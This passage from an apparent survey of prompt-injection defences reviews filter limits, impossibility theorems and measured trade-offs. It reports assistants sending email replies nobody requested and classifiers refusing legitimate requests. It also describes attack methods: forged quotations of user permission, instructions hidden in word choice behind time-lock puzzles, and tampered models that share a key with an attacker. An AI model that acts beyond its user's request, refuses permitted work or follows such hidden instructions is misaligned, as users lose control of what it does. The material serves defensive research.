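Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds it fell below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

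Hou and colleagues also found almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. They tried five kinds of adversarial training on BERT, and each left its accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of the original 94.2%.

These classifiers lose much less accuracy than image classifiers, which lose ten points or more. One likely reason is that the GCG attack leaves the original text intact, so a classifier can learn to ignore the added tokens without giving up any useful feature. In the artificial task, by contrast, the attack reverses nearly all of the useful features. Some of the tasks were also easy, and even the smallest Pythia model was at least 98% accurate on spam. The extra rounds of training also included clean examples, which may have improved clean accuracy and hidden a small loss. Comparing these models with others given the same number of extra rounds on clean text alone would separate that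 gain from any loss caused by the adversarial training.

The protection was also partly specific to the attack. Models trained against GCG resisted a weaker attack that, like GCG, adds tokens at the end of the text. When the tokens were inserted 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens were at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. This suggests that the models had partly learned to resist attacks at a particular position. Protection against changes anywhere in the text might reduce clean accuracy further, because the model could no longer discount just one part of the text.

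Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation. For every size of model in the study, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.

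## What limits apply when there is only one text to judge?

A filter that receives a single message has no majority to compare it with. Whatever method it uses, its false-refusal and missed-attack rates must add up to at least the overlap between legitimate and hostile text. If attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will raise mostly false alarms. Some recent impossibility theorems restate the overlap limit for AI agents. Others are new but rest on assumptions that few real filters meet.

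### From estimating to testing

A statistician with ten weighings of an object can identify an odd reading by comparing it with the others. When a filter has only one message, the contamination fraction is either 0 or 1. Deciding which is what statisticians call testing, rather than estimation. The filter has no other messages for comparison, so it has to rely on what its developers already know about legitimate and hostile messages.

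Write $p(x)$ for the probability that a legitimate message is $x$, $q(x)$ for the probability that a hostile one is, and $b(x)$ for the probability that the filter blocks it. The false-refusal rate is the sum of $p(x)\,b(x)$ over all messages, and the missed-attack rate is the sum of $q(x)\,(1 - b(x))$. Each message therefore adds at least the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ to the total, whatever the filter does with it. This gives

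$$\text{false refusals} + \text{missed attacks} \;\ge\; \sum_x \min\{p(x), q(x)\} = 1 - TV.$$

Here $TV$ is the total variation distance used in the two-point argument. For messages, it equals half the sum of $|p(x) - q(x)|$ over all messages $x$. A filter reaches the bound if it blocks exactly the messages that are more common among attacks.

Suppose an email assistant receives four kinds of message, with these invented frequencies.

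| Kind of message | Share of legitimate messages | Share of attacks | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correspondence | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Asks the assistant to reply | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| States that the user has already approved a reply | 8% | 40% | 8% |
| Tells the assistant to ignore earlier instructions | 2% | 20% | 2% |

The last column adds up to 40%, so the distance is 0.6. For any filter that knows only the kind of message, the two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Blocking everything except ordinary correspondence reaches this limit, with 30% false refusals and 10% missed attacks. Few users would accept that many refusals. If the operator allows only 1% false refusals, the best filter blocks half of the messages in the last row, which stops 10% of attacks.

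The attacker also has some control over the distance, and would reduce it to zero by copying the legitimate mix exactly. The main obstacle is that an attack has to get the assistant to do something, which most ordinary correspondence doesn't do.

Nobody can calculate the distance for real text, but a good classifier gives a lower bound on it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that caught 98.4% of prompt injections while flagging 1% of harmless inputs, so the distance for that test data must be at least 0.974. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that a classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't show that the distance is small, because the classifier may simply be bad.

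Garland's own subject is the software universities use to detect AI-written essays, where legitimate texts come from many writers. If a share $s$ of students write within a distance $\delta$ of AI text, a detector that catches a share $\beta$ of AI essays must wrongly accuse at least $s(\beta - \delta)$ of all honest students on average. With $s = 10\%$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 80\%$, this is 7.5%. If no student may face more than a 1% risk of false accusation, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

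The same reasoning applies to prompt filters. They will refuse far more messages from a security engineer who pastes attack text into a question than from the average user, so the false-refusal rate can be low on average but high for some people.

More texts from the same source would help. According to Garland, reliable detection takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ independent texts when the distance is $\delta$, or about a hundred for a distance of 0.1. The detectors that Shire and Kim tested can't accumulate evidence across texts because they keep no record of earlier requests.

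### Rare attacks and false alarms

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are, though the testing bound does not. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of good messages, and one message in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are attacks, and the filter flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good messages. So 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

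In general, if a share $\pi$ of messages are attacks and the filter flags a share $d$ of attacks and a share $f$ of good messages, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Catching every attack would leave this at 9% in the example. Reducing false flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 50%.

The filter makes 1,000 mistakes on these messages, while a system with no filter would make 100. The filter may still be worth having if the attacks it stops are harmful enough. Refusing about ten good messages for every attack stopped is reasonable if an attack could empty a bank account, but excessive if the worst outcome is a rude answer.

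Axelsson (1999) made this argument about break-ins to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day, twenty of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms had to be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them.

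Test sets for prompt-injection detectors usually hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), the figure was 88%. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless inputs, the best detector in that study caught 12.5% of attacks. About 99% of its alarms would be correct on the study's own mixture, but only about 1% would be correct if one message in a thousand were an attack.

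Shire and Kim calculated that, at the normal setting of the detector described above, about 89% of alarms are correct if one input in ten is an attack, but 7% are correct if one in a thousand is.

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read the record of an agent's actions after it has finished. One had an AUROC of 0.879, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, this detector would still raise twelve false alarms for every true one. Changing the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the proportion of correct alarms between 4% and 12%.

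*PromptShield* (2025) argues for comparing detectors at very low false-positive rates, because no provider would want to block even 3% of harmless use.

### When an attack and a legitimate request look the same

Someone emails an assistant asking it to process a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should act if the claim is true and not if it is false, but the text is the same in both cases.

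Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a theorem about such pairs. Suppose an agent has exactly the same information in a legitimate situation and in an attack, including its memory, the conversation so far and the results of any checks. If it acts with probability $P$, it obeys the attack with probability $P$ and blocks the legitimate request with probability $1 - P$. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that responds to the same information in the same way every time will always get one of the two situations wrong.

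This is the testing bound for two situations at a distance of zero. The general bound applies the same reasoning to every possible message and adds up the losses, so the theorem contains no new statistical limit. The theorem is still useful because it makes clear that the limit covers everything an agent knows, not only the latest message.

The theorem applies only when the agent has identical information in two situations, the action is right in one and wrong in the other, and the attacker can create the hostile situation without contradicting anything the agent has verified. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they don't prove such pairs exist in every system. They predict, plausibly, that the pairs will become more common as agents work with less supervision. The theorem also doesn't show that the average loss must be large. If hardly any legitimate requests look the same to the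 agent as hostile ones, it can refuse all the ambiguous requests and lose little.

Verification removes a pair if the check gives different results in the two situations. Suppose the assistant asks the head of department, who confirms 95% of genuine approvals and, by mistake, 1% of false ones. The distance between the two situations rises from zero to 0.94, and the lowest possible sum of the two error rates falls from 100% to 6%. An assistant could also check a digital signature, search the company's records or ask its user. Each method works for only some claims, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that attackers will switch to claims the agent can't check. Asking the user also makes the assistant less convenient.

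### The paired emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one version, the sender asserts that the assistant already has permission, for example by saying that company policy has "pre-authorized" it to send acknowledgements. In the other, the sender says that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the usual phrases of a prompt injection.

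Two detectors made by Meta could barely tell the versions apart. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59. These results are more likely due to the detectors relying on the wrong signs than to the emails being statistically indistinguishable. The clauses are visibly different, and a classifier trained on such pairs might separate them easily. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that injection detectors respond more to harmful-sounding content than to the structure of an injection, so an attack inside harmless text may not raise the score.

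The detectors also were not given the user's request. In the next test, a language model received the email with an instruction from the user either to reply to it or only to summarise it. When asked only for a summary, the model should never have sent a reply. The table shows how often it sent an email under each instruction.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, email claiming permission | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, email claiming permission |
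|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign is a version of LLaMA with extra training to resist prompt injection. In this test, that training made the model much worse at withholding replies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that it may have taught the model to resist only attacks with a recognisable form, or that it may have conflicted with their instructions, which told the model to send emails when appropriate without checking with the user first. Those instructions probably raised all the rates.

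The false claims of permission added only three or four percentage points. Most of both models' failures were replies that nobody had asked for. The user's instruction showed what to do, so these errors were avoidable and are not examples of the theorem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, sent a reply in fewer than 1% of the cases Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried.

SecAlign's training had another drawback. A model that has learned to ignore hostile text may also fail to report it. On 4,300 injections written by people, neither LLaMA nor SecAlign sent an email. But when the user asked for a summary that pointed out anything suspicious, LLaMA flagged 90% of the injections and SecAlign 55%.

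Letting a second model revise each email after seeing how the assistant responded raised the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from under 1% to 97% in 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission and quote it below the new email. This comes close to the situation in the theorem, because the assistant had no way to tell a forged quotation from a real one. An assistant that could search its user's sent mail might have caught many of the forgeries.

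Other experiments in the paper confirm that more information reduces the errors. In one, a user gave an agent a limited task, and somebody then asked for something outside that task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 30% of the time if this was the first request, but 7% if it had already handled legitimate ones. The rate fell less for two other models, from 32% to 24% and from 36% to 25%. All three still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests. The earlier requests served as a small sample of normal behaviour, which a filter that reads one message at a time doesn't have.

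### Rewriting prompts instead of blocking them

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a defence can't have all three of the following properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewritten versions.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

The proof is easiest to follow if prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1 and a prompt's harm is its position. Prompts below 0.5 are safe. The defence must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the safety threshold.

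The general proof has the same structure. Let $f(x)$ be the harm of prompt $x$, $\tau$ the threshold, and $D(x)$ the rewritten prompt. Because $D$ is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it also leaves any limit of safe prompts unchanged. If the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and includes some unsafe prompts, the safe set $\{x : f(x) < \tau\}$ does not contain all of its limits. At least one prompt $z$ on the edge of the safe set therefore has $D(z) = z$ and $f(z) = \tau$.

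Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the remaining question is whether real defences satisfy the premises. They note that a failure exactly at the threshold may be harmless. For example, if prompts are points on a line and the threshold is 0.5, a defence could leave prompts up to 0.5 unchanged and send any higher prompt $x$ to $1 - x$. This defence would be continuous and make every prompt safe except 0.5 itself.

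Under a stronger version of the theorem, a whole region stays unsafe if harm rises steeply enough beyond the edge. The rise must exceed $\ell(K+1)$ per unit of distance, where $K$ is the largest factor by which the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts, and $\ell$ is the most that harm can change per unit of distance that the defence moves a prompt. In the example on the line, harm rises by 1 per unit, but $\ell(K+1)$ is 2, so the stronger theorem doesn't apply. It applies only when harm rises much faster near the edge than it changes in the directions the defence moves prompts.

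Bhatt and colleagues tested this by mapping GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid, with prompts arranged by how indirectly they asked for something harmful and how much they appealed to authority. To satisfy the theorem's condition, they built a defence that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that reduced harm fastest. The theorem predicted that three grid cells would stay unsafe, and they did. Another defence, which could jump up to eight cells towards safety, left none of the 66 initially unsafe cells unsafe. This is consistent with the theorem because that defence was discontinuous.

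Filters that reject prompts are also discontinuous, because a tiny change can move a prompt from accepted to blocked. Bhatt and colleagues list these filters among the defences their theorem does not cover, along with checks on the model's output, human review and safety training. Abrupt cutoffs are a disadvantage when rejecting outlying measurements, but they are often appropriate for text, because changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous.

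Real text is also discrete, so there is no continuous path of prompts from a safe one to an unsafe one. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a defence with the second and third properties must rewrite at least two different prompts as the same text. This restricts defences very little, because a defence could replace every harmful prompt with "Hello" and leave the rest alone, at no loss to legitimate users.

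The trilemma is a new result, separate from the testing bound. The testing bound comes from uncertainty about which prompts are harmful, while the trilemma would hold even for a defence that could identify harmful prompts without error. Most filters can avoid the trilemma by refusing a prompt, but the testing bound still applies to them.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter has to use little compute, so it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. The version of Prompt Guard 2 that Shire and Kim tested has 86 million parameters, while large chatbots have many billions. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, this difference in computing power makes it impossible to filter prompts reliably.

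Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A toy version is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can reduce the ten squarings to calculating $2^4$. With numbers hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the puzzle's maker can still use this shortcut, but anyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

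The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request and makes a puzzle whose solution is the key.
2. The attacker writes an innocent-looking prompt and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the choice of words. If "Hi" and "Hello" are equally likely as an opening, for example, the choice can carry one binary digit.
3. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

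The hidden digits look random to a filter that can't solve the puzzle in time, so the prompt looks like any other innocent prompt.

The theorem assumes that nobody has a fast way to do the repeated squarings. Most cryptographers believe this for ordinary computers, but a quantum computer could find a shortcut. Other puzzles may resist quantum computers, though Ball and colleagues have not extended their proof to those puzzles. The theorem also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings during use. Finally, it assumes that innocent prompts vary enough in wording to hide a long message, which is realistic for a popular chatbot.

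The least realistic assumption is about the model. Ball and colleagues show that any model has a modified version that behaves the same on nearly all innocent prompts but also looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. There is no reason to expect an ordinary model to do this. The theorem therefore proves that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but leaves open whether one can protect the models in use today. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but note that attacks on cryptographic systems have often looked contrived before somebody carried them out.

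The danger is more realistic if somebody has deliberately tampered with the model. Ball and colleagues prove that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no polynomial-time filter can detect the hidden requests, even if the filter is slower than the model. This version of the result needs a weaker cryptographic assumption.

Ball and colleagues show that paraphrasing the prompt to scramble its choice of words fails if the hidden message can survive the changes, as some watermarks in text are designed to do. They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, but that proof uses a model and a standard of harm that they constructed for the purpose.

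This limit is new because it comes from a lack of computing time, not from overlap between good and bad text. With unlimited time, a filter could solve the puzzle in every prompt and find the hidden request. The total variation distance between innocent and hostile prompts is therefore close to 1, and the testing bound would allow an almost perfect filter. But for any fast filter, the two error rates add up to nearly 100%. Robust estimation also has computational gaps, but the gap for estimating the mean of normal data is small by comparison.

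A simpler version of this problem arises without cryptography when a large model can interpret a cipher or a rare language that its filter can't, because an attacker can write in it. The filter could block everything it can't interpret, but that would also block people who speak the language.

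## What do defences in use cost, and do they hold against attackers who adapt?

Some defences against prompt injection now barely reduce a language model's performance on ordinary tasks. But in a 2025 test of twelve published defences, attackers who adapted to the defences beat most of them over 90% of the time. A training method from October 2026 held up much better in its designers' tests, with no measurable loss of performance on inputs that contained no attack.

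### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email. Its developer usually knows which parts of its input to trust, and two training methods from 2024, StruQ and SecAlign, use this knowledge. The agent's software puts the user's request in one type of message and outside text in another, and extra training teaches the model to follow instructions only in the first.

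To make a training example, SecAlign takes a request with some data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette". It then adds an unrelated instruction to the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. The good response gives the recipe, and the bad one answers the question about yoga. Let $m$ be the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the good response, minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the bad one. Training minimises

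$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}})}\right),$$

where $m_{\text{new}}$ belongs to the model in training and $m_{\text{old}}$ to the original model, both reading the input with the added instruction. The constant $\beta$ is often 0.1. The loss falls as the new model favours the good response more strongly than the original did.

The SecAlign paper reported a negligible loss of ability, but larger tests contradicted this. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks for agents. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks and the defended one 6.2%. The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time before SecAlign training and never afterwards, but a model that completes so few tasks is also less likely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

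The fault lay in the training examples. SecAlign always put the unrelated instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. On AgentDojo that was often the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the added instructions at the beginning instead, which raised task completion from 15.5% to 84.5%. (The 15.5% model already had Meta-SecAlign's other improvement, which is to take the training responses from the undefended model itself instead of an older one.)

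The final figure of 84.5% is far above the undefended model's 59.8%, so the robustness premium appears to be negative. This is peculiar to Llama-3.3-70B, which often failed to call a tool or called tools in a loop until the new training happened to fix both problems. The three other models that Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested on AgentDojo each completed one or two fewer of the 97 tasks when defended, which is probably a better guide to the premium.

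A model without a defence can also have a low attack success rate because its general ability is low. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), an undefended model with 8 billion parameters had an attack success rate of zero, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks.

### Reading the results as a curve

Developers can also defend a model without retraining it. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) put five artificial tokens in front of the input. They optimise the vectors that represent these tokens, which are on average more than a hundred times as large as those of real words. A developer who trusts all the input can leave the tokens out and use the original model.

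Chen, Wang and colleagues compared this defence with six others on the same four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows their results averaged across models. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo. The optimised attack was GCG, run with full knowledge of the model and the defence.

| Defence | Win rate with no attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of optimised attack |
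|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 75% | 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 29.9% | 68% | Over 99% |
| DefensiveTokens | 29.7% | 2% | 49% |
| StruQ, training a small add-on | 29.6% | 1% | 38% |
| SecAlign, training a small add-on | 28.7% | 1% | 37% |
| StruQ, training the whole model | 28.1% | 0% | 29% |
| A warning not to obey the data | 27.4% | 59% | 98% |
| Automatically optimised instructions | 21.4% | 53% | 69% |

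One can read such a table like a table of estimators, by comparing rows with about the same clean performance. The second, third and fourth rows lose essentially no clean performance, but the optimised attack almost always beats the defence in the second row and beats StruQ's add-on only 38% of the time. Repeating the request loses so little clean performance because it protects very little. It resembles Huber's estimator with $k = 10$, which is practically the mean.

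The last two defences are worse than DefensiveTokens in every column. Among the rest, stronger protection generally comes with a lower win rate. Moving from StruQ's add-on to training the whole model lowers the win rate by 1.5 points and the success of the optimised attack by 9 points. Most of the drop in win rate came from one model, Falcon3. The averages hide even larger differences in protection between models. The optimised attack beat SecAlign 1% to 2% of the time on the two Llama models but 65% and 82% of the time on the other two.

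Meta-SecAlign has a setting that works much like Huber's $k$. Its training produces changes to the model's weights, which a developer can apply fully or partly. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that stronger settings lowered the average attack rate considerably and average performance only slightly. But they weighted each benchmark by its number of examples, so AgentDojo's 97 tasks count for little beside the 9,160 examples in another benchmark, SEP. SecAlign's loss of 52 of the AgentDojo tasks would lower such an average by less than 0.6 points.

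### Lost answers and extra computation

Anthropic protects its Claude models, mainly against jailbreaks, with separate classifier models that check what users write and what Claude writes back. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the computation needed for each response.

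Statistical efficiency measures how much data an estimator needs but not how long it takes to run, so it doesn't account for a defence's extra computation. A refusal leaves one user without an answer, while extra computation raises the operator's bill and may slow the service for everyone. With a fixed number of computers, an operator who needs 23.7% more computation per response can serve about 19% fewer requests.

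*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that reduces both refusals and computing overhead. A linear probe, a very simple classifier, monitors every exchange, and a larger classifier forms a second stage. The system refuses 0.05% of real queries, and its false-refusal rate should be lower because some of those refusals are presumably justified. The paper reports a computing overhead of 3.5%, but this is relative to the previous system rather than an unprotected model, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 23.7%.

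False refusals still limit what Anthropic's newer models can do in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the model's classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. The classifiers make fewer of these mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Training a model to refuse can have the same drawback. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

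CaMeL, a system from 2025, keeps instructions and data apart by design. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program that lists the steps. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools, and can only return information such as an address. A hostile email can therefore supply a false address but can't add a step to the program.

Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, while an undefended system completed 84%. Part of this loss seems hard to avoid. If a user tells an agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions in them, nobody can write out the steps before reading the notices.

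### Attackers who adapt

Most of the attack success rates so far come from fixed attacks, written before the defence existed or without regard to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

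Every type of defence in the study was vulnerable. Two defences that rely on careful prompt wording had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. In a competition to break the defences, more than 500 people collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

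By contrast, an attacker who sees the data first can at most double the unavoidable error in estimating its centre. The proof of this limit covers every way of placing the bad readings. The text defences had no such proof, and their designers had tuned them to particular examples of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not measure how much work each defence forced attackers to do. A defence that stops the first attempt but not the five-hundredth may still be worth having if most attackers give up early. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they call limited but useful because they can block unsophisticated attacks.

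The study is a reason for caution about *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (Wang, Hosseini and Feizi, 2025), which tested its low-overhead defence only on fixed attacks. The defence adds worked examples to the prompt in which a model lists the relevant and reliable documents before answering. With one bad document in ten, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy under prompt injection from 3% to 50%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 60% to 63%, a difference of three questions. An attacker who knew about the list could try to make a bad document look reliable.

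### Training against stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues noted that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new attacks throughout training. A year later, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to prompt injection. For each training example, a program makes 240 attempts to find an injected instruction that works on the current version of the model, and the model then trains on the most effective one.

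They also changed the loss. An ideal defended model would respond to an attacked input exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean one:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{attacked}}) = \pi_{\text{undefended}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is a model's probability distribution over responses to an input $x$. A model that met this condition would have full protection and a robustness premium of zero. Nobody has such a model, but the right-hand side is available during training because the developers made each attacked input from a clean one. SecPO therefore uses the original model's response to the clean input as its reference, whereas SecAlign uses that model's response to the attacked input.

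Suppose, as an invented example, that $m$ is −40 for the original model on the attacked input and +40 on the clean input, and that training has brought the new model's $m$ to +20 on the attacked input. With $\beta = 0.1$, SecAlign's loss compares +20 with −40, so $\beta\,(m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}})$ is $0.1 \times 60 = 6$. The loss is only 0.002, and training has almost no further effect on this example. SecPO compares +20 with +40, which gives −2 and a loss of 2.1, so training continues.

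On AgentDojo, Chen, Peng and colleagues allowed an adaptive attacker up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases. The attacker succeeded in 65 cases against undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 63 with Meta-SecAlign and 7 with SecPO. In all their AgentDojo tests, the software also repeated the user's request after the data. With no attack, the SecPO model completed 88 of the 97 tasks and the undefended model completed 87. The two models' averages over six other benchmarks differed by less than half a point. The stronger training attacks and the new loss each contributed to the protection.

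Almost all the extra computation happens during training. The full procedure took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training the larger Qwen model with the attacks found in that run took 7 hours on 8 of these processors. The trained model needs no extra computation to answer a request.

These results are promising, but they probably overstate the protection. Seven successes in 80 cases are compatible with a true success rate of about 4% to 17% for that attack alone. The three main adaptive attacks were all automated, and people had outperformed automated attacks in the earlier study. Chen, Peng and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't use the model's weights, although they have published those weights. They argue that attacks using the weights produce unreadable text that a simple filter can catch. Chawin Sitawarin, who developed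 the search attack for Nasr and colleagues, is a co-author of *SecPO*, which counts in favour of its tests.

Their definition of the problem also excludes cases where an agent should follow instructions in the data, so it leaves out some of the performance that defences lose when there is no attack. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark meant to test whether defences are practical, comes closer to such cases because what the agent reads should affect what it does next. The SecPO model completed 43 of the benchmark's 60 tasks, the same number as the undefended model. *AgentDyn* reports that its attacks are weak against the latest models, so it is less informative about protection.

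Commercial models have improved too. Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. According to a summary of the card by the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The protection is excellent if 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked. But if it is the share of single attempts that worked, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed 56% of the time.

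*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, reports a further improvement in resisting indirect injection. It also describes a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which tends to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. Attackers made the same kind of claim in the paired emails discussed earlier, where SecAlign's training made a model worse at withholding replies.

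### The measurements side by side

Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the defence, then with it. The last two columns show attack success rates unless otherwise noted.

| Defence and date | Model and task | Clean performance | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign (2024) | Llama-3.3-70B, AgentDojo | 59.8% → 6.2% | 14.7% → 0% | – |
| Meta-SecAlign (July 2025) | Llama-3.3-70B, AgentDojo | 59.8% → 84.5% | 14.7% → 1.9% | 96% with the defence |
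| Meta-SecAlign (July 2025) | Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo | 89.7% → 87.6% | 26.9% → 2.2% | 81.3% → 78.8%, 800 attempts |
| SecPO (October 2026) | Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo | 89.7% → 90.7% | 26.9% → 0% | 81.3% → 8.8%, 800 attempts |
| DefensiveTokens (July 2025) | Four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, general requests | 29.8% → 29.7% (win rate) | 75% → 2% | 95% → 49%, attacker knows the model and the defence |
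| *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (April 2025) | GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 60% → 63% | 91% → 20% | – |
| Constitutional Classifiers (January 2025) | Claude, real conversations | 0.38 points more refusals, 23.7% more computation | Resisted a varied set of unfamiliar jailbreaks | – |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) | Claude, real queries | 0.05% refused | – | Testers found no universal jailbreak that met the study's standard |
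| CaMeL (2025) | AgentDojo | 84% → 77% | Can't add steps to the program | Can't add steps to the program |

Only the two rows for Qwen3.6-27B allow a direct comparison of defences against an adaptive attacker. Their clean results differ by three tasks out of 97, so most of the difference in protection comes with no visible loss of clean performance. The two defences would have looked almost equally good if they had been tested only against fixed attacks.

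### Attacks tried and attacks possible

Let $R(a)$ be the success rate of an attack $a$ against some defence. Researchers can measure it only for the attacks they try, so

$$\max_{a\ \text{tried}} R(a) \;\le\; \sup_{a\ \text{allowed}} R(a).$$

The left side is a measured attack rate and the right side is the true worst case. Better attacks can only raise the left side. A breakdown point limits the right side directly, because its definition covers every way of altering the permitted number of readings.

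Certified document voting also gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. If RobustRAG's certificate is sound, its worst-case accuracy in the earlier example is between the certified 38% and the 72% measured under attack. Meta-SecAlign had no certificate, so its worst-case attack success rate could be anywhere from the measured 2% to 100%.

Testing a defence on more fixed attacks does not show whether it holds against an attacker who adapts. AgentDojo has 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and none of the fixed attacks on them succeeded against SecPO. This is good evidence that the true success rate of those attacks is below about 0.3%, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.8% of cases.

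CaMeL's guarantee covers any wording an attacker might use, but only some kinds of harm. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page, the summary may still repeat a false statement from the page. The guarantee also holds only if the software that runs the program has no errors. Still, in return for the seven points it loses, CaMeL provides protection that doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of.

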